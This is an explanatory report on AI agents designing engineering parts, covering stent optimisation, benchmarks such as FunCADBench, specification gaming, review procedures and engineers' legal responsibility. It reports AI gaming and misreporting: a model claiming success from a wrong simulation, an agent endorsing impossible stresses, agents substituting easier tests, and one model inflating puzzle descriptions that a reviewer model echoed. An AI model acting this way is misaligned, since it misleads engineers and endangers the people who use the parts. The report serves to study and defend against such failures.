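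The first is a flat plate with a hole, an example that comes with Tosca. The aim is to lower the highest stress at the edge of the hole. Tosca lowered it by 36%. Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next design, reached 27%, but it could change only the height and width of the hole. The agents could also add up to eight bumps, which gave them 26 values to adjust in all. Four language models had three runs each. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 46 to 47% and GPT-6 Astra 40 to 45%, so all six of their runs beat Tosca. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 4 ranged from 27 to 40%, and three of their six runs beat Tosca.

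The other problem is a simplified single crown with only four values, which every method could change. With 12 simulations, random search found no improvement, and Bayesian optimisation lowered the strain by 8.6 to 15.4%, with a median of 10.2%. The nine language-model sessions that used all their simulations lowered it by 10.1 to 22.3%. Ten others stopped early, mostly because they hit a spending cap, and lowered it by 6.2% at most. Before running the classical optimisers, the researchers decided that a language model would count as better only if it beat the median Bayesian result in at least two of its three sessions, and only Kimi did.

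For a part with four adjustable values, then, an engineer could reasonably use Bayesian optimisation and save the cost of the language model. The agent is more useful when there are many more values than simulations, though the three problems also differ in other ways that could explain this.

### What people did, and a test of leaving it to the AI

Nobody intervened during the final run, but people had already done a lot of the engineering. They

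- chose the stent
- chose the objective, the limits and their tolerances
- wrote the geometry parametrisation and the code that turns a design file into a CAD model
- wrote the simulation set-up, including the material data, balloon, supports and mesh
- decided which results the agent would receive and wrote the program that scores each design
- set the budget and provided the tools

The parametrisation took the most work, and every new part needs its own. The agent helped by listing changes it could not make with the existing parameters. After one pilot session it listed "Localized, smoothly blended shoulder reinforcement", and the researchers added the bumps. The final run therefore benefited from the pilot sessions, even though its instructions contained nothing from them. At the end of the final run, the agent requested a way to set the width of the legs separately. Tosca had used that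 freedom to thin the legs of the single-reply design.

The researchers deliberately did not let the agent set up the simulation. In a separate test, they described a simple task in plain language and had six language models write everything, including the simulation. The task was to shape a metal bar so that it strained as little as possible when pulled, without using more metal or reducing the pulling force. The right answer is a bar of uniform width. Five of the models wrote a working set-up in 10 of their 11 sessions and found the right answer in 9 of those 10.

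Qwen 3.5, the weakest, managed it in one of nine sessions. In five, it never got the starting design to run, partly because of a fault in how the researchers' system passed on error messages. In the other three, it reported success based on a simulation that ran but measured the wrong thing. One simulation used a material that always springs back, one had a pulling force of zero, and one produced no strain. An unloaded bar hardly strains, so a mistake like this can look like an excellent design.

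Starostina and colleagues conclude that weaker models accept wrong set-ups, but only one model did so in this test. The same model had improved the crown by about 10% when people gave it a correct set-up, so a model that can refine a design may still fail to detect that a simulation is testing the wrong thing. The stronger models did well on a bar problem with a known answer, but nobody has tested them on a set-up as complicated as the stent's.

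### The percentage trap

People can also write a faulty limit. Stents shorten as they expand, and doctors need to know by how much to choose the right length. The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, recommends in its stent guidance that manufacturers report the shortening as a percentage of the stent's length on the catheter.

Percentage shortening is useful to a doctor comparing finished stents, but it is a poor limit for a search that can change the stent's length, because a longer stent can have a lower percentage without shortening any less. A 20 mm stent that shortens by 1 mm loses 5% of its length, while a 25 mm stent that shortens by 1 mm loses 4%. The longer stent could even shorten by 1.2 mm and still have a lower percentage, at 4.8%.

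This was a practical problem in the pilot sessions. GPT-6 Astra lengthened the stent in two of the three single-reply answers in which it had the information that the part was a stent. It may have done so for other reasons, but a percentage limit on shortening would have rewarded the change either way. The researchers therefore set the limit in millimetres.

### How far the result carries, and a faster agent

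The agent improved the stent in both runs, by 26% in the pilot sessions and 32% in the final run. Two runs are too few to tell how much the result varies, and only one language model worked on the stent. The original was based on an openly published research design and may have been easier to improve than a good commercial stent. Its crown tips were almost a fifth narrower than its struts, so the crowns bent mostly at their weakest point. All the evidence comes from simulations, and the agent wrote in its final summary that its results "are not a fracture, fatigue, or clinical validation".

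Another agent from 2026 does more of the work itself, and much faster. *TurboAgent* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on the language model DeepSeek V3.2 that designs compressor blades like those in jet engines. An engineer types in the desired air flow, pressure ratio and efficiency. A trained generative model proposes blades described by 21 values, and a second network predicts their performance within milliseconds. The language model can then steer an optimisation based on those predictions, and ordinary simulations check the chosen blades. The whole process takes about 30 minutes on 30 processor cores. In one test, the optimisation raised the predicted efficiency by 1.61% and the pressure ratio by 3.02%.

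In the stent study, people fixed the objective and the limits before the run. In *TurboAgent*, the language model sets the weights of the objectives and constraints, based on the engineer's request and the results so far. An engineer who asks for more efficiency and more pressure may therefore not know how the system balanced the two.

Somebody should also have questioned the stresses in the published example. The agent recommended a blade with a maximum stress of 10.6 gigapascals and called it "within design limits for advanced compressor alloys". A common titanium alloy that Du and colleagues mention as a possible blade material begins to deform permanently at about 0.9 gigapascals. The four finalists had stresses between 3.95 and 15.3 gigapascals, so the structural simulation probably contained an error, perhaps in its units. The agent still used these numbers to compare the blades, and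 Du and colleagues present the exchange as evidence that it can evaluate structural integrity.

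## Checking that an AI-made design does what was meant

The agent that recommended a compressor blade with a stress of 10.6 gigapascals had run a physics simulation, but nobody checked whether the result made sense. Such checks matter more when an AI does the designing, because a program that searches for high-scoring designs will also find ones that score well only because of errors in the scoring.

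Specification gaming means satisfying an objective or constraint as written while defeating its purpose, as a longer stent could have done under a percentage limit on shortening. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising AI behaviour, divides it into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the score rewards the wrong thing, and people have to change it. In the second, the score is reasonable, but a gap in the simulation or test lets a design score well without doing the job, and people have to close that gap.

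### Why a strong search finds the gaps

In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolutionary search to develop software for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable, and the software adjusts the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Feldt expected a long search, but solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) recounts that these solutions created an enormous force. The number was too large for the computer's memory, so it rolled over to zero, and the simulation scored this as no stress on the aircraft or the pilot.

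An engineer testing a few designs by hand would probably never have found this fault. Suppose one design in 10,000 triggers it. Someone who tries 30 designs at random has a 0.3% chance of finding one that does, while a program that tries 50,000 has a 99.3% chance. Because that design has the best score, the program then keeps it and makes variations of it. A real search also moves towards higher scores instead of picking at random, so it may find the fault much sooner.

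Lehman and colleagues add that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than solving the real problem. Experts also leave out limits that seem too obvious to state. One evolutionary search designed a lens system that met the formal specification and performed twice as well as earlier designs, but one lens was over 20 metres thick. Both collections are selected anecdotes, so they show that such failures happen but not how often.

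The same kind of search can also find something valuable. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual experiments from the optical parts in the laboratory, looking for ways to produce complex entanglement between photons. Entanglement is a quantum link between the properties of separate particles. The program could use two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions (roughly, with three possible matching colours). Krenn assumed that the limit was 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions, but a week later the program had found an arrangement with ten.

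The program had arranged the light paths so that the photons all came from one crystal or all came from the other, in a quantum superposition of the two possibilities. Their crystal of origin provided the extra dimension. The program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that Krenn didn't know about and that nobody had connected with this kind of entanglement. The result led Krenn's group to a link between quantum experiments and graph theory, and several laboratories have since observed some of the effects it predicts.

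No one could tell Feldt's result from Krenn's by score alone, since both were better than an expert had thought possible. People saw the difference only when they worked out how each result came about. A surprisingly good score is therefore a reason to investigate a design before accepting or rejecting it.

### Creativity against control

It is hard to know in advance which limits on a program's output are harmless. If Krenn had told the program to discard anything above nine dimensions as an error, it would have discarded the discovery, whereas a limit on lens thickness would have excluded only useless designs.

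Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argue that creativity and control are fundamentally in tension in open-ended search, which keeps producing new kinds of things instead of heading for one target. They distinguish the ideal objective (what people want) from the explicit incentives (what the program rewards). In ordinary optimisation, the incentive is nearly always a direct translation of the objective, as when "a light bracket" becomes "low mass". In open-ended search, it is often only a guess about which conditions will lead to something good. For example, biological evolution favoured survival and reproduction, and human intelligence was one of many results. Such indirect incentives can produce things that nobody could have specified, but they also make bad results harder to rule out.

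Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies trying to develop a particular technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything, including discoveries that could help people build weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may share, which probably slows progress badly. Ecoffet and colleagues do not claim to know the best arrangement. Breeders have produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, which suggests that people can reshape the products of an open-ended process such as evolution afterwards. But the cane toads people released in Australia caused ecological havoc and failed to solve the problem they were brought in for.

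Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the stronger claim that in open-ended AI, improving any two of safety, speed and novelty necessarily worsens the third. Their example is OpenClaw, an agent platform whose users built more than 5,400 add-on skills within 60 days, while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the skill registry. This shows that safety can fall behind rapid growth, but not that it must, because a team with poor tests could switch to better ones and gain safety without losing novelty.

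Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping the search close to known safe behaviour, or limiting how much each result may differ from the last. In the bathroom example, a search that stayed close to proven wall brackets would never have found the floor-to-ceiling pole.

They also answer three objections. The first is that open-ended systems may learn to cooperate without outside control. They reply that cooperation in controlled settings may not last elsewhere. The second is that safety limits may be ineffective or may stifle useful work. They reply that they want to analyse the risks early and set tighter limits where failure would be severe, not restrict all such research. The third is that open-ended search can improve safety by generating varied and difficult tests. They accept this but say the risks still need analysis. Feldt's experience supports the third objection, because it led to early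 work on using evolutionary search to find software bugs.

The tension is milder in most engineering design. The stent agent, for example, had a fixed objective and fixed limits. A bad bracket hurts nobody while it exists only in a simulation, so a firm can let the AI explore a wide range of designs and be strict about which ones it accepts. The firm then depends heavily on its tests.

### Physics tests inside the design loop

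Two systems from May 2026 use physics tests while the agent is still designing. *Physics-in-the-loop*, by Elias Berger and colleagues, is for structural parts. According to *Can It Actually Work?* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the system checks the geometry and returns finite-element stresses and safety factors, which compare a part's strength with the stress on it. *Self-Improving CAD Generation Agents with Finite Element Analysis as Feedback* works in a similar way. Such feedback can show that a bracket is too weak for the loads someone entered, but not that a load is missing. A stress calculation for one load also reveals little about whether a machine with moving parts will work.

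FunCADBench, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, tests whether AI agents can design working mechanisms. It covers 46 families, including clamps, scissors, combination locks, bicycles and alarm clocks. The agent receives a description of what the mechanism must do and has to deliver a CAD assembly that does it in simulation.

Designing a fair test is difficult because different mechanisms can do the same job. One alarm clock may run on a spring that the user winds and another on a weight that the user lifts, so a test that winds a spring won't work on the second. FunCADBench therefore gives each family an abstract test template, which fixes the operations, measurements and pass criteria but not the parts. A test-binding agent, separate from the agent that designs the mechanism, then fits the template to each design.

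The template for one wiper test refers only to an input and a wiper angle. The test-binding agent identified the crank as the input and a rocking arm's angle as the one to measure, then set up the simulation accordingly. It was not allowed to change the geometry. To pass, the wiper had to make at least three sweeps of 88°, return to within 1° of the same position, and keep its joints within 0.2 mm of each other. An ordinary program compared the measurements with these limits, and a separate check looked for parts that pass through one another. The full system, FunCAD-Harness, returns the detailed results to the designing agent and repeats every test after each revision.

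Four language models each had one attempt of up to three hours at each of 46 tasks. Between them, they solved 34. All four solved most of the simple tasks, but even the strongest, Fable 5.1, solved only five of the 15 high-complexity ones. All four did worst on tasks that depend on contact, where parts have to catch, slide or release. When Grok 4.6 could make up to eight attempts and read the records of earlier ones, it solved 36 tasks, including six that no model had solved in a single attempt.

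Zhang and colleagues also varied the support that two of the models received. The table shows how many of the 46 tasks each solved:

| Support | GPT-6 Astra | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements only | 1 | 3 |
| Requirements and simulation tools | 8 | 10 |
| Full harness, with only pass or fail as feedback | 0 | 8 |
| Full harness, but the designing agent sees no images | 20 | 18 |
| Full harness | 22 | 19 |

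Giving the agents a simulator helped, but organising the tests around the required functions helped more. Agents that chose their own tests left gaps. For example, Astra ran its alarm clock's timekeeping mechanism for ten simulated minutes and tested the striker separately. It never tested setting, triggering and stopping the alarm in sequence, and the hour wheel overlapped the alarm lever. When its test of a loaded ratchet screwdriver failed for numerical reasons, Grok switched to a short test that no longer covered the drive and return strokes.

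The detail of the feedback also mattered. With only pass-or-fail feedback, Grok solved 8 tasks instead of 19 and Astra solved none, partly because it delivered unfinished work. Images made little difference, since the agents worked mostly from CAD code and simulation results.

Part of the harness's advantage may come from its tests using the same templates as the final evaluation. With one attempt per task, small differences such as 22 against 20 could easily be chance. The simulation also treats parts as rigid, so a mechanism that passes could still snap in use. Zhang and colleagues printed and operated several designs, including a two-digit counter and a gravity timer, but as examples rather than to measure how often simulated successes work in reality.

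### A checking procedure

Suppose an agent submits the thin bracket arm, 48 mm deep and 2.5 mm wide, as the lightest design that meets the stress limit. A firm could have caught the problem at several points, and no single check would have been enough:

| Step | Failure it catches | Failure it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Read each requirement against its purpose | A requirement that a useless design could meet | A fault in the simulation software |
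| Keep the scoring out of the agent's hands | An easier test that the agent substitutes for the original | A test that was wrong from the start |
| Rebuild the design afresh | A score that belongs to an older version | An error that the software repeats every time |
| Test it in an independent model | A quirk of one simulation | An assumption that both models share |
| Vary the loads and tolerances | A design with no margin | A condition that nobody thought of varying |
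| Build and test a prototype | Physics that the models leave out | Slow or rare failures, or a faulty test rig |

The first step can start before the search begins. The engineer looks for the worst design that would meet each requirement. "Supports 1,500 newtons" leaves out the direction of the load, so an arm that folds under a sideways load would pass. "Leaves room for a hand" omits how much of the rail must be clear, so a design with room only at one end would pass. An AI can help by proposing such designs. The engineer then adds any missing limits, including ones that seem too obvious to write down.

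To keep control of the scoring, the firm should let the agent submit designs but not edit the loads, the scoring program or the result. FunCAD-Harness mostly does this, but it lets the designing agent request changes to some operating conditions. When the wiper failed its first evaluation, the agent asked for gentler speed control and a longer observation period. The wiper then passed with the same geometry. These changes may have been reasonable, since a real wiper also needs suitable motor control, and the harness records the old and new values. But the firm should treat such a request as a change to the requirements and have a person approve it.

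Rebuilding means giving the delivered files to someone else, who regenerates the CAD model, the mesh and the simulation on a clean computer. An agent may produce dozens of versions overnight, and a repair to one part can break another. FunCADBench therefore instructs its test-binding agent not to claim that a design works by combining passes from different versions. Rebuilding would not have exposed Feldt's fault, because the same software would have rolled the force over to zero again.

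A different simulation program might have exposed it. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest searching in a less accurate simulation and testing the results in a more accurate one, though they acknowledge that this does not fully represent the real world. The stent's fuller simulation revealed problems that the simple one could not. For a simple part, the independent model can be a formula. The bending formula gives 125 megapascals for the bracket arm, so if the simulation reports 60, someone has to explain the difference. The person who sets up the second model should work from the brief instead of copying the first set-up. If both models assume a perfectly rigid wall, comparing them will not expose the error when the real wall is plasterboard.

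Varying the loads matters especially for optimised designs, because the search tends to remove any margin not written into the requirements. Suppose a resident also pushes the bracket arm sideways with 150 newtons, a tenth of the downward load. The extra stress is 6 × 150 × 80 / (48 × 2.5²), or 240 megapascals. Added to the original 125, this brings the stress at the worst corner to 365 megapascals, well above the 250 at which the steel begins to bend permanently. In the heavier arm, 40 mm wide and 12 mm deep, the same push adds only about 4 megapascals.

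The engineer should also test the design with different dimensions, levels of friction and numbers of uses. In FunCADBench, a gripper designed by Fable passed a short test but left the object tipped over after releasing it. The next grasp missed, and the gripping force was zero instead of the required minimum of 10 newtons. Fable widened the contact pads and the support, and lowered the limit on the input force. The second grasp then reached 14.4 newtons.

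A prototype tests a design with real materials, joints and workmanship, and its measurements can show where the simulation needs correcting. But a design can pass even a physical test without doing what was intended. In 2002, as Dharna and colleagues recount, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used evolutionary search on real hardware to find a circuit that produced a steady 25 kHz signal. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but it was acting as a radio and might have produced nothing in another room. It was amplifying signals from nearby computers, and these signals looked stable during the two-millisecond test.

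A technician who bolts the bracket to a steel bench could make a similar mistake, because the test would show that the bracket is strong but not that the bathroom wall can hold it. The technician should therefore test several prototype brackets on the same kind of wall, under repeated loads. Even then, a week-long test cannot show what years of damp will do, and passing the tests does not amount to legal approval.

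### AI reviewers and shared blind spots

AI reviewers can do much of this checking. They can compare fifty designs with every requirement, look for missing load cases and set up a different test for each mechanism. FunCADBench relies on GPT-6 Astra to set up the final tests for all the designs, including its own. Fable still solved more tasks than Astra, so the results show no obvious favouritism. But Astra could make the same mistake about how a latch works in both its design and the test.

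A reviewer can also rely too much on the designer's explanation. Dharna and colleagues describe a system in which one language model wrote programming puzzles and another identified the skills needed to solve them. The first model began adding comments that described the puzzles as needing complex skills, even when the code was simple. The second model repeated these descriptions instead of checking the code. The researchers solved the problem by hiding the comments. A firm could likewise have an AI reviewer examine a bracket's geometry and requirements before it sees the designing agent's claim that the arm is "reinforced against side loads".

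Adding more reviewers doesn't help much if they all have the same blind spots. Suppose a fraction p of designs have a dangerous flaw, and a fraction s of those flaws come from a mistaken belief that the designer and every reviewer share. All the reviewers miss these. Each reviewer independently misses a fraction m of the remaining flaws. With k reviewers, the fraction of all designs that have a flaw nobody catches is

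p × [s + (1 − s) × mᵏ].

In an invented example, 10% of designs are flawed and each reviewer misses 10% of the flaws. If reviewers miss flaws independently, 1% of all designs are flawed and get past one reviewer, and 0.1% get past two. If half the flaws come from beliefs that the designer and all the reviewers share, every reviewer misses that half. The figures then rise to 5.5% and 5.05%, and adding more reviewers cannot bring them below 5%. FunCADBench cannot supply real figures because it used a single model to set up all the final tests.

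Checking the design with a model from another company may help, but models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes. A different kind of evidence is probably more useful, such as a calculation by ordinary software, a load test, or an inspection by someone who has seen the bathroom. An engineer who has read only the manager's email may miss the same thing as the agent. But any optical engineer would notice a lens 20 metres thick, even if the requirements didn't mention thickness.

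AI reviewers are safest for finding faults, because an engineer can confirm a suspected fault with a calculation or a test. A report of no faults is harder to verify, so it shouldn't be a reason to skip the load test.

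## Approving the design and answering for it

After the bracket is tested, a named engineer decides whether the results are good enough to install it beside a bath. By approving the design, the engineer also agrees to answer for it if it fails.

An engineer who approves a design can be held responsible for it even if someone else made it. In July 1981, two suspended walkways in a Kansas City hotel fell and killed 114 people. In the original drawings, both walkways hung from the same long steel rods. The steel fabricator's drawings used two shorter sets instead, so the lower walkway hung from the upper one, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The engineering firm approved those drawings, and Missouri later revoked the licences of two of the firm's engineers. An engineer who approves a bracket designed by an AI agent is in a similar position.

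### Responsible charge

Each US state licenses its own engineers. The *Model Law* (2023), a template for state legislation from NCEES, the council of US licensing boards, aims to protect public health, safety and welfare. It bases each licence on an individual's qualifications and makes it non-transferable. An individual can take an exam before practising and answer questions about a design. Licensed engineers can also lose their careers over a bad design, so they have a strong reason to refuse a dangerous job even when the client is impatient.

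Responsible charge is a licensed engineer's direct control of, and personal responsibility for, engineering work issued under that engineer's name. The Model Law defines it as "direct control and personal supervision". By putting a seal on the final drawings, the engineer certifies having done the work or having been in responsible charge of it. Under NCEES's *Model Rules* (2022), the engineer must meet and document four conditions:

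- the client made the request to the engineer or the engineer's firm
- the engineer supervised the preparation and contributed before the work was complete
- the engineer reviewed the final documents
- the engineer had the authority to change them, and made any changes they needed

An agent that designs a bracket overnight puts the second condition at risk. Under *Responsible Charge*, a position statement of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), the engineer should be actively engaged from conception to completion. An engineer who set the loads and limits, looked at intermediate results and redirected the agent could probably show this. Someone who first opens the file in the morning could not show that engagement, even if the bracket is good and they then check it carefully.

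The Model Rules allow an engineer to take over a design in some cases, such as when the original engineer is unavailable. The successor must redo all the professional work, including the calculations and building code research, but not the drafting. This rule suggests how much work it takes to adopt a finished design, although it wasn't written for AI.

The states word the duty differently. The Alabama Administrative Code adds legal responsibility for the work, and the Nebraska Administrative Code's *Direct Supervision of Work* requires continuous involvement. Under rule text in the Florida Administrative Register, the engineer is expected to know the technical abilities of the people doing the work. If an AI agent did the work, the engineer would need to know which kinds of problem it tends to get wrong.

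Many designers work outside this system. Most US states exempt engineers who design products for the manufacturer that employs them, and the UK doesn't require a licence for most engineering. For a drill or a stent, product law therefore matters more than an engineer's seal.

### An ethics opinion on AI-made drawings

NSPE's ethics board applied responsible charge to AI in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an opinion on a hypothetical case that *PE Matters* (2025) listed as new. An environmental engineer whose mentor has just retired uses AI to draft a report on a groundwater contaminant and plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checks the report thoroughly but only glances over the plans. The client then finds that the plans have misaligned dimensions and lack safety features required by local regulations.

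The board found that using AI for the plans was not unethical in itself, but the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge before sealing them. AI-made technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as a person's. The board compared the AI to an intern: the engineer should set the constraints, challenge the recommendations and understand the result before accepting it. It had taken a similar view of older software, allowing engineers in 1990 to seal drawings made with computer-aided design and, in a 1998 case, condemning an engineer who offered to design facilities with the help of a CD-ROM without experience of such work.

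The opinion is less convincing on two other points. In its discussion, the board treats the AI's contribution as something the engineer should have disclosed, yet it concludes that engineers have no obligation to disclose unless the contract requires it. A firm can avoid the question by settling it in the contract. The board also says that putting the client's data into an "open-source" AI amounted to making it public. But open source describes how people may use and share the software. A firm can run such a system on its own computers without sending the data anywhere, whereas a closed commercial service may store it.

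The case was also easy because the client spotted the mistakes. The opinion does not settle how much checking is enough when an engineer has supervised the agent properly and a subtle flaw remains.

### What other professional bodies expect

Professional bodies largely agree that responsibility stays with the engineer. The American Society of Civil Engineers says in *Policy Statement 573* (2024) that AI "cannot be held accountable". *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), the ACEC Research Institute's report on US engineering firms, holds the licensed engineer responsible however a project uses AI. In August 2025, NCEES, the council of licensing boards, adopted a similar position that asks engineers to check AI results independently and document the methods, data and assumptions behind them (*Licensure Exchange*, 2025). The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent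 this position to the state's engineers in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), but noted that it was not part of Idaho law or rules. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors treats AI as a tool that its laws do not directly ban.

The most demanding text, the 2025 guidance on AI from the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, requires the engineer to be able to reproduce the AI's output without any AI program. For the bracket arm, the engineer could do this with the bending formula. For the stent, the requirement is ambiguous. If it means arriving at the same 1,620 crown values unaided, probably nobody could meet it, but a competent engineer could if it means rebuilding the finished shape and repeating the simulation with ordinary software. The second reading better fits the aim of protecting the public,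 because a person can confirm that a design is safe without being able to invent it.

In NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, explains how to investigate complaints. Cornett wants investigators to ask whether AI was "the right tool, used the right way", with proper oversight and full acceptance of responsibility. Cornett recommends using AI for scheduling and summaries before using it on sealed work, but some firms already go well beyond those first uses by letting agents redesign parts.

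Another NSPE position would extend responsibility to the people who build and deploy AI, holding them to the same standards as licensed engineers if their systems directly affect public safety. This would help with faults that no user can see, although the maker of a general-purpose model may not know that someone is using it to design brackets.

In the UK, professional institutions perform some of the functions of US licensing boards. CIBSE, the Chartered Institution of Building Services Engineers, published a position statement on responsible AI in November 2026. It covers opportunities, risks and safeguards, Traviss (2026) reports in *CIBSE publishes position statement on responsible AI in building engineering*. The statement was the first task of a working group that includes engineers, architects and an AI lawyer, according to CIBSE Journal's *CIBSE assembles AI working group to shape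 future of building services*. In March, FM Business Daily's *Shaping the future of building services in 2026* (2026) reported that the group was also developing a framework for validation and accountability. The framework could be more useful to an engineer than a general statement if it specifies what evidence to keep.

Surveyors already have a binding standard for using AI. RICS's *Responsible use of AI elevates surveyors' professional judgement* explains that it took effect on 9 March 2026 and applies to AI outputs that materially affect the service. Engineering firms could use a similar threshold, so that minor uses, such as correcting the spelling on a drawing, don't require a validation report.

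### The law in December 2026

Professional duties fall mostly on individuals, while product law falls mostly on companies. Three EU laws and one piece of US guidance matter most for AI-made designs:

| Rule | Date of application | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) | Products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 | The manufacturer compensates people for harm from a defect, even if nobody was careless |
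| EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) | 20 January 2027 | The manufacturer assesses the risks, documents the design and declares that the machine complies |
| EU AI Act (2024/1689), high-risk rules | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | The provider builds the AI so that people can understand, override and stop it |
| US patent office guidance on AI-assisted inventions | 28 November 2025 | The application names a human being who conceived the invention |

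Under the Product Liability Directive, a resident hurt by the bracket has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A company counts as the manufacturer if it makes the product, has someone else design or make it, or sells it under its own name. It therefore can't escape liability by saying that an agent designed the product. The directive also treats software as a product, including AI systems and the digital files that control a cutting machine or 3D printer. A firm that sells such a file for the bracket can be liable even if it doesn't make the bracket itself. It is less clear whether the resident could also claim against the maker of the design agent.

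Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and if it fails to, they presume that the product was defective. They can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one and the injured person shows that one is likely. A manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. But that defence depends on what anyone could have known, so it fails if an ordinary load test would have exposed the flaw, even if the firm's own engineer could not follow the agent's design.

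The Machinery Regulation covers the press that bends the steel but not the bracket, which has no powered moving parts. The maker of a press has the same duties whether a person or an agent designed it, and must keep the technical documentation for ten years. If one of the machine's safety functions relies on a system that changes its own behaviour through machine learning, an independent body must also assess it.

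The AI Act's high-risk rules likewise mainly concern what an AI system does in use. They can apply to AI that decides whether a lift's doors may close, but usually not to an agent that only helped design the lift. The rules were due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them and to leave AI in machinery mainly to the Machinery Regulation. Makers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025, including telling companies that build on their models what the models can and cannot do. A firm choosing a design agent should ask its supplier for this information.

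Who invented a design is a separate legal question from who is liable for it. In 2022 a US appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Vidal* that only a human can be an inventor under patent law. The patent office's 2025 guidance treats AI as a tool and applies the traditional test of conception, which requires the inventor to have formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. It replaced 2024 guidance that used the test for joint inventors to judge whether a person had contributed enough alongside an AI. An engineer who worked out a new folding joint and had an agent choose its dimensions has a good claim to be the inventor. One who asked for "a better bracket" and received a joint nobody had imagined has a much weaker claim, so the firm could be fully liable for the joint but unable to patent it.

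### Answering for a design that nobody fully follows

The law can make someone pay for a bad design without settling whether anyone deserves blame. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can know and control how it behaves. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer answers for faults and the operator for misuse. A machine that learns may act in ways that neither could have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do.

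This argument is weaker for a design agent than for a machine that keeps learning while people use it. The bracket does not change after the agent has finished, so an engineer can inspect it, test it under load and reject it. The engineer has to know why the arm holds but not why the agent chose it, just as engineers have long used alloys found by trial and error. The stent is a harder case because no short calculation covers its shape, so the engineer has to rely on simulations that leave things out.

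Other philosophers, including Daniel Tigard in 2021, deny that there is a gap. A common argument is that people who choose to use something unpredictable take on responsibility for what it does, as a dog owner does. That explains why the firm should pay, but it doesn't follow that the engineer is to blame, or that anyone can tell the resident's daughter why the bracket broke. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, also writing in 2021, argued that there are several gaps, because being to blame, explaining oneself, answering to the public and preventing the next accident are different things.

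Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven had earlier proposed a remedy, mainly for weapons and self-driving cars, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions for such control. The first, tracking, is that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of the situation. An agent that strengthens the arm when it learns that residents lean sideways on the rail is tracking one of those reasons. The second, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and recognises that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects. Neither condition requires a person to make every decision, so an agent could set all 1,620 crown values under meaningful human control. An engineer who clicks "approve" for each value might still have no real control.

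One objection is that people's reasons conflict. The manager wants a cheap rail and the resident wants a safe one, and the tracking condition alone does not settle whose reasons should take priority. Another objection is that the tracing condition does not specify how much understanding is enough. One practical test, from a rule quoted by the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, is whether the engineer can answer questions about the decisions. For the bracket, a colleague could ask which part would fail first and what kind of wall the calculation assumed.

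The most serious practical objection is that a firm can appear to satisfy tracing by naming someone who has no real power. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they take the blame for a system they barely controlled. To avoid this, the firm has to give the approver enough time and information to judge the design, and the authority to stop it.

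### How approval becomes empty

A firm can keep every signature in place while its reviews stop preventing much harm. If u is the number of unsound designs in every 100 and c is the share of them that the reviewer catches, then u × (1 − c) unsound designs get through. These invented figures show what can happen when the AI improves:

| | Older AI, alert reviewer | Better AI, equally alert reviewer | Better AI, less alert reviewer |
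|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound designs in 100 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Share caught | 70% | 70% | 25% |
| Unsound designs caught | 7 | 2.8 | 1 |
| Unsound designs approved | 3 | 1.2 | 3 |

The better AI makes fewer than half as many unsound designs, but if the reviewer becomes less alert, three bad brackets still get through and residents are no safer. Four would get through without any review, so the reviewer now catches only one. At half an hour per design, the firm used to spend about 7 hours of review for each bad design it caught, and now spends 50.

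The firm could not detect the problem from its ordinary records. It would see rejections fall from seven to one and might credit the AI's better designs, which are only part of the reason. To measure the reviewer separately, the firm can add designs with known flaws, without telling the reviewer which ones they are, and remove them before anyone builds them. With 20 such designs, the alert reviewer would catch about 14 and the less alert one about 5. If the catch rate is low, the firm can give the reviewer fewer designs or more time, or rely more on physical tests. Reviewers may pay less attention when an AI is usually right, but the engineer in the third column may also have too many designs to check.

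### What a design record should hold

Someone investigating a broken bracket needs to know what the approver knew and decided. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors tells engineers to keep the data inputs and outputs, the calculations and drawings, the processing methods, their assessment of the AI tool and the validation procedures. For a design made with an agent, a useful record would contain:

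- the brief and the requirements, with the reason for each one and the person who accepted it
- the AI system and its version, the instructions and data it received, and the tools it could use
- the geometry parametrisation and simulation set-up, and who checked them
- the main alternatives and why the team rejected them
- every change to a limit or test, with the old and new values and the person who allowed it
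- the results of all checks, including failed ones, and any that did not use AI
- what the approver examined, questioned and changed, and the doubts that remained
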